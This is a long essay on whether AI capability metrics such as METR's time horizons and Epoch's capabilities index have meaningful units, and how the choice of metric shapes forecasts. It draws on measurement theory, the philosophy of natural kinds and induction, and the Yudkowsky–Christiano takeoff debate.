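Zvi argues that the unreleased models change the shape of the record. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off step and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. Scores from later models can help distinguish a step from a faster rate. After a one-off gain of 6 points, later models would stay 6 points above the old line. If the rate had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, they would be 14 points above it after one year and 28 after two. The unreleased models' scores fit the faster rate better, but they are not conclusive on their own because 1.7 lies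 well within the confidence interval around 1.9.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements about the findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Companies also choose which models to release, so the public may see a jump where a company's researchers saw a series of smaller steps.

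## Whether AI capability has a unit

Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Reading this as a 1.9-fold speedup in progress requires assuming that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. Calling a change "gradual", "accelerating" or "a big step" requires the same assumption, because these terms all compare distances on the vertical axis. If the axis only ranks models, a curve drawn on it has no definite shape.

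### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association spent seven years debating whether sensations such as loudness can be measured, and its members never agreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how much one can change the numbers without losing what they represent.

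| Scale | Example | Permitted change | A claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any that keeps the order | The new model is better than the old one |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | This step was half as big as the last one |
| Ratio | Length | Multiply by a positive constant | The new model is twice as capable |

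He also listed nominal scales, in which numbers are only labels, like those on footballers' shirts.

A claim is meaningful on a scale if it stays true after every change to the scores that the scale permits. Suppose three models score 2, 4 and 5, so that the first step is twice the second. Cubing the scores gives 8, 64 and 125, which keeps the order but makes the second step larger. An ordinal scale permits any change that keeps the order, so it can't show which step was bigger or whether progress sped up. Both comparisons are meaningful on an interval scale. A claim of exponential growth needs a ratio scale, because a constant percentage increase makes sense only if the scale has a true zero.

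The type of scale also depends on what the numbers are supposed to measure. A model that scores 60 percent on a math test has answered twice as many questions correctly as one that scores 30 percent, but the scores may show only that it is better at math, not how much better.

### Two steps on three axes

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. How large the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 looks compared with the step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the metric.

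| Axis | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 | Second step as a share of the first | Pace of the second relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, in points | 24.2 | 5.6 | 23% | 1.1 times |
| Time horizon, in minutes | 210 | 505 | 240% | 12 times |
| Time horizon, in doublings | 5.9 | 1.75 | 30% | 1.4 times |

Depending on the axis, the second step was either about a quarter the size of the first or more than twice its size. The second step took 6 months and the first took 29, so progress was faster on all three axes, but the speedup could be slight or very large.

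Revisions to METR's and Epoch's figures matter much less than the choice between minutes and doublings. METR's horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5, 3.5 and 214 minutes, predate the correction that cut recent values by up to 20 percent, while the 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 came after it. If the correction lowered GPT-5's value by the full 20 percent, the second step would be 327 percent of the first in minutes and 37 percent in doublings. Another edition of Epoch's index puts Opus 4.6 at 155.0 instead of 155.6, which would lower the 23 percent to about 21.

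### Where the index gets its intervals

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), which Gregory Lewis wrote as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argues that no existing axis measures AI capability in equal units. Lewis distinguishes the link between a test score and the underlying trait from the link between that trait and what people care about. Even loose links can preserve rank order, but they may not preserve the size of differences. For example, faster footballers are better, other things being equal, but a player who runs 10 percent faster is not necessarily 10 percent better at football.

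The ECI's intervals come from its link function, the curve that Epoch assumes between ability and score. With the usual logistic curve, going from 98 to 99.5 percent on a test takes as large a gain in ability as going from 50 to 80 percent. With a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, the first gain would be a twentieth of the second. According to Lewis, both curves fitted about equally well in the paper behind the index, explaining 86.4 and 86.8 percent of the variation in scores.

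Better data could in principle decide between link functions. Chess officials replaced the bell curve with the logistic curve in their rating system because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the bell curve predicted. But AI benchmarks provide little reliable information near 0 and 100 percent, where the candidate curves differ most.

Lewis doesn't think a different link function would change the broad shape of the ECI. He is more worried by the assumption that the benchmarks' curves differ only in being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the results determine only the order of the models.

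Designers also change the tests as models improve, because they want benchmarks that separate the current leaders. If progress slowed while each new benchmark became more sensitive to small differences in ability, scores could keep rising at the same rate. Epoch's method can distinguish this from steady progress only by relying on the assumed link function.

Lewis thinks something similar may have produced the acceleration that both Epoch and METR date to 2024. In Epoch's fit, scores rise about 1.5 times as steeply with ability on benchmarks released since the start of 2024 as on earlier ones. Many of the newer benchmarks also test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark whose scores rise less steeply with ability, showed no acceleration.

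METR's tasks are similarly divided. Roughly the easiest quarter take people a few seconds, and most of the rest take much longer. Long tasks magnify small gains in reliability, as long answers do when scored by exact match. Measured progress on METR's tasks sped up at about the point where models had mastered the short ones, so a constant rate of underlying improvement could have produced the speedup.

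The seam also has a paradoxical effect on the horizons. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on all the short tasks it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about 25 percent, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and drops below 50 percent at a shorter task length. Still, Lewis calls his explanation of the 2024 acceleration far from conclusive. Progress could really have sped up while benchmarks became more sensitive, and Epoch's method could have correctly accounted for the change in sensitivity.

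### One picture in two units

A chart of the ECI suggests steady improvement, while a chart of time horizons in hours shows an exponential surge. Lewis argues that they are essentially the same chart with the vertical axis transformed. METR's formula for the chance that a model completes a task is

1/(1 + e^(−α(log h − log t))),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and α is the steepness of the curve. Epoch's formula has the same form, with ability in place of log h and difficulty in place of log t. If ability in this sense rises steadily, the horizon in hours must rise exponentially. On METR's tasks, each extra 6 percentage points of total score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

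The worked example fits this reasonably well, with 4.1 ECI points per doubling in the first step and 3.2 in the second. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's blog post, reports an even closer relationship. A straight line from Anthropic's index to the logarithm of the horizon explained more than 99 percent of the variation. The line predicted horizons of 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. The second prediction is hard to check because METR's longest task takes 30 hours.

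Such close agreement is good evidence that the two measures track the same thing, but it doesn't show which one has equal units. When a LessWrong commenter objected that taking logarithms produces the straight line, Lewis replied that logarithms make the data easier to display. Whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm is a separate question.

He leans towards the logarithm. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder relative to that person's ability, so exponential growth in time horizons may reflect how people work more than how AI improves. On tasks taken from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the outsiders who supplied the standard times. Familiarity with the code must explain part of that gap, and it would be strange to call the engineers ten times as able.

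If every minute counts as an equal unit of capability, then the update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which raised the horizon from 293 minutes to 719, would be more progress than the whole previous history of AI. Lewis admits that someone could accept this and say that capability really does grow exponentially, but they would have to say the same about a child who goes from times tables to a doctorate in mathematics.

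### How temperature got its scale

Scientists once had the same difficulty with heat, as Chang (2007) describes in *Inventing temperature*. A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands as it warms. To check that it expands equally for equal rises in temperature, scientists would already need to know the temperatures. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement: we infer a quantity X from an observable quantity Y through a law X = f(Y), but can't test the law without another way of finding X.

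The choice of liquid made a large difference. NYU's course notes on *Inventing Temperature* give readings from three thermometers that all showed 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol thermometer read 44 and the water thermometer read 26. Setting GPT-4 to 0 and Opus 4.6 to 100 on each of the three AI axes allows the same comparison, and puts GPT-5 at 81 on the ECI, 77 in doublings and 29 in minutes.

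In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the true temperature scale by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. He concluded that mercury was best. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Physicists needed a better theory of heat to settle the matter, but they would have to test that theory with thermometers.

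Henri Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s by asking the easier question of whether thermometers of the same type agree with each other. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. Since an object can't have two temperatures at once, the mercury thermometers could not all be right. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that Regnault had shown air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals but had not proved them correct.

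Thermodynamics provided a unit of temperature that didn't depend on any particular substance. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined a degree so that an ideal engine would extract the same work from a given quantity of heat for every degree the heat descended. He later switched to the scale that bears his name, on which the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat the engine takes in to the heat it gives out. In modern terms, his first scale is the logarithm of his second. Even a very successful theory therefore left a choice much like the one between hours and doublings. A commenter on Lewis's essay points out that one could still treat the step from 10 to 100 kelvin as equal to the step from 100 to 1,000.

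AI researchers could copy Regnault's test by building two indices from separate halves of the available benchmarks and checking whether they agree on the sizes of the gaps between models. Lewis is pessimistic about the comparison with thermometers, because thermometers mostly differed by small distortions while AI measures differ in their basic shape, and because AI has few fixed points like freezing and boiling. Minutes and ECI points do differ in basic shape. But the positions that the ECI and doublings give GPT-5 are only 4 points apart, closer than mercury and alcohol were at the midpoint.

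### Testing for equal intervals by order alone

In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a way to test whether an attribute has equal intervals without assuming a unit in advance. Their theory, conjoint measurement, applies when two factors jointly produce an outcome, as a model's ability and a test's easiness together produce a score. It uses only the order of the outcomes. Suppose three models take three tests, with these invented scores:

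| Model | Hard test | Medium test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Middling | 25% | 45% | 70% |
| Strong | 40% | 65% | 85% |

If ability and easiness simply add up, the table has to satisfy a condition that measurement theorists call double cancellation:

1. The weak model does better on the medium test (30 percent) than the middling model does on the hard one (25). Moving from the hard test to the medium one must therefore help more than moving from the weak model to the middling one.
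2. The middling model does better on the easy test (70) than the strong model does on the medium one (65). Moving from the medium test to the easy one must help more than moving from the middling model to the strong one.
3. Adding these together, moving from the hard test to the easy one must help more than moving from the weak model to the strong one. The weak model should therefore do better on the easy test than the strong model does on the hard one.

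It does, by 50 percent to 40. If the strong model had scored 55 percent on the hard test, no rescaling of the scores could have made each one the sum of a model's ability and a test's easiness.

The same kind of comparison can identify equal intervals. If switching from the hard test to the medium one exactly offsets both the gap between the weak and middling models and the gap between the middling and strong models, the two gaps are equal. Luce and Tukey proved that such comparisons determine an interval scale, given a sufficiently fine range of cases and a few further conditions.

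The psychologist Joel Michell complains that his colleagues usually skip this step. *History and Philosophy of Measurement* (Michell, 2004) defines measurement as estimating the ratio between a magnitude and a unit. On this view, whether an attribute such as intelligence has magnitudes at all is a factual question. Stevens defined measurement more loosely, as assigning numbers by any consistent rule. According to Lewis, Michell objects that psychologists assume in their statistical models that an attribute is quantitative instead of testing whether it is.

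The same objection applies to the ECI. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number per model reproduces scores on 39 benchmarks very well. This is good evidence that models can be ranked by general ability, but it doesn't test whether equal gaps on the index are equal differences in ability. The index also lets benchmarks differ in how steeply their scores rise with ability. When two benchmarks differ in steepness, their curves cross, so one is harder for weaker models and the other is harder for stronger models. Scores therefore can't depend only on the sum of a model's ability and a benchmark's easiness.

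Researchers could avoid this by choosing tests with the same steepness. In the Rasch model, which assumes equal steepness, a given gain in ability adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds of success on every question. Lewis accepts that this could produce a true interval scale, but says the scale would measure the ability to answer test questions correctly, which may not be proportional to mathematical skill or whatever else the questions were meant to assess.

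Michell has also pointed out a paradox. If every question had a sharp threshold, with all models above it succeeding and all below it failing, the results would show only the order of the models. So the intervals between models seem to depend on the models being inconsistent. Lewis replies that a question with a sharp threshold is less informative than one with a range of success rates. But this reply helps only if the inconsistency comes from the ability itself and isn't just noise.

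Even if a table passed all of Luce and Tukey's tests, its two factors could be represented as either adding or multiplying, because replacing each number x with e^x turns sums into products. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, Michell himself agrees that more than one numerical structure satisfies the rules of addition and that the choice among them is arbitrary. Conjoint measurement could therefore show that capability is a quantity, but not whether to measure it in doublings or in hours.

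### Defences of a chosen unit

Some AI measures have real units. In the standard model of contests, doubling a player's strength doubles its odds of winning against every opponent, so strength has a true zero and meaningful ratios. This works well for chess, where being good mostly means winning, but less well for jobs. If one programmer is 10 percent more productive than another, a very careful employer would almost always choose the better one, while a careless employer would choose almost at random. The odds of being chosen would therefore depend heavily on the employer as well as on the programmers' productivity.

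Human working time is another natural unit. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay on the EA Forum, criticises people who read meaning into the slope of ordinary benchmark scores, but is less critical of time horizons, the profits that AI agents earn, and studies of how much faster people work with AI. Converting between natural units is difficult, however, and a fivefold increase in time horizons came with only a modest change in how fast engineers worked. Lewis notes that as horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers went from finding a 20 percent slowdown with AI to a 20 percent speed-up, though the second figure has many caveats.

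Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, because money is already the unit of economic value. But a trend measured in a true unit may still be unsafe to extrapolate. One commenter on his essay points out that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

A scale may also be justified by its usefulness. Stevens thought that most scales in psychology were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, researchers should not average them, but he allowed "a kind of pragmatic sanction" for doing so because the results were often fruitful. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, went further and criticised the use of Stevens's categories to decide which statistics to apply. Epoch AI is similarly practical. It uses the logarithm of the time horizon because progress is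 then close to a straight line, and it judges its curves by how well they predict later models.

Accurate predictions justify using a scale and a curve together, but they can't show which unit is correct. A straight line in doublings and the matching exponential curve in minutes give the same forecast for next year's time horizon, so either can be used to predict when models will complete 40-hour tasks. They give different answers about whether progress is speeding up, because the rate of improvement is constant in doublings but rises in minutes.

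There is also a middle position between order and equal intervals, because people can often rank gaps without measuring them. Lewis gives the example of democracy, where the gap between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. A rough ranking like this could support the claim that one advance in AI was much bigger than another, at least in extreme cases. It helps less when the gaps are similar or people's impressions conflict with the index. An early version of Epoch's index made the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 about half as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while most people had the opposite impression. Epoch's researchers suggested that sparse data on the older models might be the cause.

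Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to supply a unit in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions per level. A language model then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A question about where someone with a false belief will look for a marble might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

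A model's ability on each scale depends on how its success rate changes with the level of demand, not on which other models took the test. This removes one of Lewis's main worries, because new models and benchmarks can't shift the scale. The rubrics also separate difficulty from quantity. Ten easy additions are harder to get right than one when all ten must be correct, but Zhou and colleagues assign the increase to a scale called Volume and leave the demand for quantitative reasoning unchanged. In their tests on 15 language models, the demand levels predicted success on individual questions better than rival methods, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

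Accurate predictions don't establish that levels 2 and 3 are as far apart as levels 3 and 4, since the levels depend on how the researchers worded the rubrics. The results may also depend on which model does the rating. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses most of the scales, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to assign the levels. But because the levels are fixed before any new model answers the questions, researchers could use them to run Luce and Tukey's test on AI systems.

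## Whether the plotted quantity fixes what is being extrapolated

Even if forecasters agreed on a unit, they would still have to choose which quantity to plot, and two reasonable choices can give contradictory forecasts. In the hypothetical series of models whose loss halves with each tenfold increase in size, the two smallest could both score zero on a 200-question test marked by exact match. A forecaster who extrapolates the scores expects the third model to score zero too. Another forecaster plots the loss, which fell from 1 to 0.5, expects 0.25 next, and calculates that the third model will get about 8 percent of the questions right. Both assume that the earlier pattern will continue, but they apply that assumption to different quantities.

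The example suggests a general argument:

1. To extrapolate is to assume that future cases will continue a pattern found in past ones.
2. A pattern is always in some property, and the same models can be constant in one property while changing in another.
3. A metric selects the property.
4. The metric therefore partly settles what counts as "more of the same".

The plotted quantity only partly fixes what is being extrapolated, because forecasters also choose the models, the horizontal axis and the type of curve, and because the data rule out many curves. The third step is also ambiguous, because choosing a property to measure is different from creating it. A thermometer measures a bath's temperature and not its other properties, but the water would be just as hot without it. Philosophers have long argued about whether properties and groupings exist independently in this way.

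### Green, grue and entrenchment

Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called an object "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds not examined before the date.

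The definition of "grue" mentions a date, which makes the word look artificial. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. For that person, the definition of "green" mentions a date too. So logic alone doesn't show which pair of words is the natural one.

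A similar pair of hypotheses fits the early results on three-digit addition. Every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters failed, which fits both the hypothesis that all GPT-3 models fail and the contrived hypothesis that they fail below 100 billion parameters and succeed above it. The model with 175 billion parameters then got 80 percent of the sums right, so the contrived hypothesis would have given the better forecast. But it would have been useless in advance, because the small models' results gave no reason to put the change at 100 billion parameters instead of 50 billion or 500 billion.

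*From Approximation to Emergence* makes the same point in statistical terms. Without an assumption about how new cases relate to old ones, a predictor can be perfect on every case observed so far and still behave arbitrarily on new ones.

Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. His test was entrenchment, which depends on how often people have used the predicate, or another that applies to the same things, to make predictions. People have made many predictions using "green" and almost none using "grue", so Goodman would choose the prediction that uses "green" when the two conflict. If two conflicting hypotheses use equally entrenched predicates, neither is projectible until further evidence rules one out.

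Entrenchment rules out the contrived property of failing below 100 billion parameters, but it can't decide between loss and exact match, since researchers have long used both. It also counts against new measures, such as METR's time horizon, just because they are new. And it doesn't explain why some predicates work, so a forecaster can't use it to judge when a familiar one is about to fail.

W. V. Quine tried to explain this in "Natural Kinds" (1969) by connecting projectible predicates with kinds, and kinds with similarity. People are born with a rough sense of which things are alike, and natural selection favoured those whose sense of similarity led to good predictions about food and danger. Science then replaces this sense with better standards. For example, zoologists group the marsupial mouse with the kangaroo, even though it looks more like an ordinary mouse.

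People have no evolved instinct for which language models are alike. On Quine's account, we should therefore expect their first groupings, such as by parameter count or by company, to be replaced by others as theory improves.

### Miller's reversal

The choice of quantities can also affect which of two forecasts is more accurate. In "The Accuracy of Predictions" (1975), the philosopher David Miller considered two false theories, one of which comes closer than the other to the true values of several quantities. He showed that the ranking can reverse if we replace those quantities with a different set that contains the same information, so that we can calculate either set from the other.

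Suppose two forecasters predict the best score on a test in each of the next two years.

| Quantity | True value | Forecast A | Forecast B | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in year 1 | 40 | 42 | 43 | A |
| Score in year 2 | 50 | 48 | 54 | A |
| Gain from year 1 to year 2 | 10 | 6 | 11 | B |
| Score in year 3 if the gain repeats | 60 | 54 | 65 | B |

Forecast A is closer on the year 1 and year 2 scores, while forecast B is closer on the gain and the line's value in year 3. The two scores can be calculated from the gain and the year 3 value. Subtracting the gain from the year 3 value gives the year 2 score, 60 − 10 = 50, and subtracting the gain again gives the year 1 score, 50 − 10 = 40.

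Changing the scale of a single quantity has a weaker effect. If the true score is 50 and the forecasts are 53 and 54, then 53 is closer on every scale that preserves the order of scores. A change of scale can alter which forecast is closer only if one is too high and the other too low. For example, 40 is closer to 50 than 61 is in points, but 61 is closer on a logarithmic scale. Miller's reversal is more general because it combines quantities, so it works even when both forecasts of a score are too high, as they are in year 1.

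For a single test, scores are arguably more basic than gains, because testers observe scores and calculate gains from them. This argument is less convincing for the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scores are themselves estimates.

Miller's result concerns only how wrong a forecast is. A forecast that gets both scores exactly right also gets the gain exactly right, whatever quantities we choose. But forecasts of AI progress are rarely exact, and people judge them by how close they come.

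### Kinds held together by mechanisms

Richard Boyd, in papers from the late 1980s onwards, argued that many kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Biological species are the usual example. No visible trait belongs to every tiger, since some are white and some have lost a leg, but common ancestry and interbreeding keep most of the traits together, so a zoologist who has studied fifty tigers can predict a good deal about the next one. On this view, the mechanism determines what the kind is, and a metric can only track that kind more or less accurately.

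The philosopher Vladimír Havlík makes a related objection in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* He calls definitions of emergence based on the shape of a curve "too phenomenological", because they describe how an ability appears and leave out what happens inside the network. He imagines that researchers had built only very large models. They would never have seen small models fail, so they could not have defined any ability as emergent with respect to size, but the abilities would still have had causes.

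Havlík adds that plotting a continuous metric would not change whether a model gains an ability. This is convincing for a model that gets every sum right, but less convincing for one that gets 8 percent right. We can't say whether the second model can add until we set a minimum success rate, and that minimum is part of a metric.

The mechanism view accounts well for two models with equal loss, a small one trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly. In most records larger models also have lower loss, so either property could be the one that matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* illustrates this general problem with a toy example in which a shortcut predicts the right answer in every training environment. The shortcut can't be detected from the data unless its connection with the answer varies between environments. Training small models for longer than large ones varies the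 connection between size and loss in the same way.

Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that those with equal loss had about equal scores. If this is because the models work alike inside, loss is a better guide than size to which models are of the same kind. But equal scores are only indirect evidence that the models work alike, since two networks can get the same share of arithmetic problems right by different methods.

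Other properties vary with size. Larger models cost more to run, and Gu and colleagues found that training a small model for longer did not make up for its limited capacity to store rare facts. Two models may therefore belong in the same group for some predictions but not for others, just as a bat is grouped with whales as a mammal and with owls as a nocturnal hunter.

Reasoning models are a harder case. Epoch found that they form a separate, steeper line on three metrics, but one line was enough for the index based on WeirdML V2. Someone who thinks that reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning make these models a kind can reply that WeirdML V2 is insensitive to the difference. Boyd's account allows this, because members of a kind need not differ from outsiders in every property. But if every metric without a separate line counts as insensitive, no result could show that reasoning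 models are not a kind.

The explanation can be tested if it also predicts where the separate line should appear. Epoch suggested that recent training had not focused on working without tools and with few attempts. If so, other tests with those restrictions should show one line, and relaxing the restrictions on WeirdML V2 should produce two lines. Even then, Epoch warned, the label might cover several changes at once.

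A forecaster can benefit from a mechanism without understanding it in detail. Havlík suggests that a network's abilities may be impossible to derive from the activity of its neurons except by training the network. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Mark Bedau, who calls such systems weakly emergent. If this is right, nobody will calculate the next model's skills from first principles. But Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated loss successfully without deriving it from neurons, so behaviour that can't be derived can still follow a regular trend.

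### Emergence defined relative to a metric

A stronger position makes the metric part of what emergence means. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines an ability by the formula

A_s(λ) = E[m(M_s, x, y)].

Here M_s is the model at stage s of a series, x is a question, y is its correct answer, and m is a scoring rule that gives a number from 0 to 1. E is the average over questions drawn from a stated distribution, which depends on the task condition λ. The stages can differ in model size, point in training, variety of data or context length. The series of models, the distribution of questions and the scoring rule are all part of the definition.

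An ability measured in this way is a candidate for emergence if its curve is smooth for every finite system but approaches a limit that changes sharply near some critical value. The claim that addition emerges is so far incomplete until someone specifies the models, the sums and the scoring. If one researcher scores by exact match and another counts wrong digits, they may reach opposite conclusions about the same answers without contradicting each other.

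How the model is prompted also matters. A model may pick up a task from examples in its prompt, so the text recommends comparing prompts with no examples, a few examples, and instructions alone. Its chapter on new environments treats a change of scoring rule as a change in the distribution on which people test the model, much like a change of question format.

This is a useful practice for reporting results, but it helps little with the two models of equal loss. Suppose the large one has four times as many parameters, and both score 40 percent. If s is size, the two results form a flat line, and extending it gives 40 percent for a model four times larger again. If s is loss, the results fall on a single point, which gives no trend to extend to a model with lower loss. Both series fit the definition, so a forecaster needs some other reason to prefer one.

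For reasoning models, the relative definition yields two series on each of three metrics and perhaps one on the fourth. This matches Epoch's results but doesn't explain why the three metrics agree, so it provides no basis for predicting the result on a fifth.

The text addresses this with a second definition: an ability is mechanistically emergent if it depends on an internal mechanism that differs in kind from the one in smaller models. Researchers should test for this by intervening on the network, for example by disabling part of it and checking whether the ability disappears. The text treats emergence as a hypothesis to break down and test, not as an explanation. The metric-relative definition describes an observation, which the mechanistic one may explain.

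### The purpose of the forecast

A third view is that the choice of what to plot depends on what the forecaster needs to know, not on mechanisms or definitions. In Miller's example, someone should prefer forecast A for the year 2 score and forecast B for how fast scores are rising, without needing to ask which is more accurate overall.

The same approach explains why people might classify the two models of equal loss differently. A safety team that wants to know what the models can do has good reason to group them by loss. A phone manufacturer cares more about size, because the small model might fit in a phone's memory and the large one might not. Likewise, someone forecasting how well AI will write software with tools should probably give reasoning models their own line, but someone forecasting performance on tasks like those in WeirdML V2 has less reason to do so.

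The purpose of a forecast determines which question it should answer, but doesn't make the answer predictable. The quantity someone wants to know may also be the wrong one to extrapolate. On the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step test, for example, no model had completed the full attack before Claude Mythos Preview, but the average number of steps completed was already rising.

It therefore makes sense to choose which outcome to forecast based on the forecast's purpose, and to use evidence to decide which quantity to extrapolate. Forecasters who predict loss first and then convert it into accuracy already separate these two choices. Their method requires an extra assumption about the conversion, which may be wrong.

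### Whether metrics reveal kinds or make them

The argument at the start of this section is compatible with two claims. One is that a good metric reveals a grouping of models that already existed. The other is that the metric creates the grouping, so models belong together only because someone scored them in a certain way.

Checking whether models grouped by a metric share other properties can help show whether the metric created the group or revealed it. Suppose someone calls every model that scores above 50 percent on a certain exam a "passer". If passers have nothing else in common, the exam created the group. If they also do better on unrelated tests, fail in similar ways and contain similar internal circuits, the exam probably revealed a group that another metric could have found. Loss does fairly well by this standard in Du and colleagues' results, where it predicted scores on 12 tests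 not used to calculate it. It does less well in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where models with similar loss on their training text differed in whether they could answer exam questions.

Boyd's position lies between the two claims. He thought scientists adapt their categories to the causal structure of the world to make successful inferences. Their interests affect which categories they develop, but interest alone can't make an inference succeed. Chemists and cooks can both have good reasons for how they classify salts, but either classification can still lead to wrong predictions about what will dissolve.

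Metrics can also create kinds of AI model more literally, by changing what developers build. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that when a score becomes a target, models and developers may specialise in whatever the score rewards. If companies train their models on programming and mathematics because software can check the answers, models that are unusually good at those subjects will become common. These models will share real mechanisms that exist partly because of how people measured progress.

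This is a reason to distrust a long, smooth trend on a benchmark that developers are optimising for. The trend may continue for as long as they keep optimising, while the scores become less closely related to other abilities.

### Smooth curves found after the event

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI, debated whether its arrival would be gradual. Under a test Christiano had proposed in 2018, gradual progress means that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky replied that after almost any invention, people can look back and find something that changed continuously, but that doesn't mean they had any warning.

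One of his examples was the first nuclear reactor, which was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became fully so. The multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, rose smoothly past 1. After 10,000 generations, a population of neutrons shrinks to about 0.005 percent of its size if the factor is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. The change from 0.999 to 1.001 looks small on a chart of the factor, even though it determines whether the population shrinks or grows.

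Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although people can measure it only vaguely. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a third-tier journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The two steps are equal on a logarithmic chart of IQ, but people identify that metric only later.

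Nuclear weapons allow a similar choice. Uranium can release millions of times as much energy per kilogram as a chemical explosive, but the first atomic bombs were comparable to conventional ones in explosive power per dollar. Someone can therefore make the progress look abrupt or continuous by choosing which measure to plot.

A search through many metrics for one that looks smooth can easily succeed by chance. If each of 20 metrics has an independent 10 percent chance of looking smooth by luck, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. The same arithmetic applies to jumps, so a sudden rise found by searching through many metrics is equally weak evidence against gradual progress.

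Christiano expected smooth change mainly in quantities that many people are working hard to improve, because those people will already have taken the easy gains. He gave the same answer to Yudkowsky's comparison with human evolution. According to Alexander, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, yet only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, so technological ability could change abruptly while the traits under selection changed gradually. Companies, by contrast, will try to make AI as useful as they can.

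Christiano also asked Yudkowsky to name some quantities and bet on them. He suggested that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's programming model at the time, might soon reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. He argued that if Yudkowsky wanted credit for foreseeing surprises, he should be willing to say in advance what would surprise gradualists next.

Yudkowsky answered that the milestones he cared about were hard to define until after they happened. He also expected many ordinary trends to continue until shortly before a catastrophe, so he and Christiano might make the same forecasts for years. In a later exchange he took up an argument by the writer Gwern Branwen about perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. GPT-3's perplexity could be close to what a trend line predicted, but nobody had used the line to work out which abilities would appear at which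 perplexity. Yudkowsky compared the gradualist argument to a shell game because people point to a smooth quantity and then draw conclusions about a different one that jumps.

Christiano replied that he was willing to directly forecast the things people care about, including benchmark scores, the jobs AI does and the money people pay for it. If Yudkowsky thought those were the wrong measures, he could propose others. This answers the charge of switching quantities well, provided the forecasts really are about the outcomes people care about. It is also fair to ask Yudkowsky for alternatives, since a view compatible with any trend until the end is hard to test before then.

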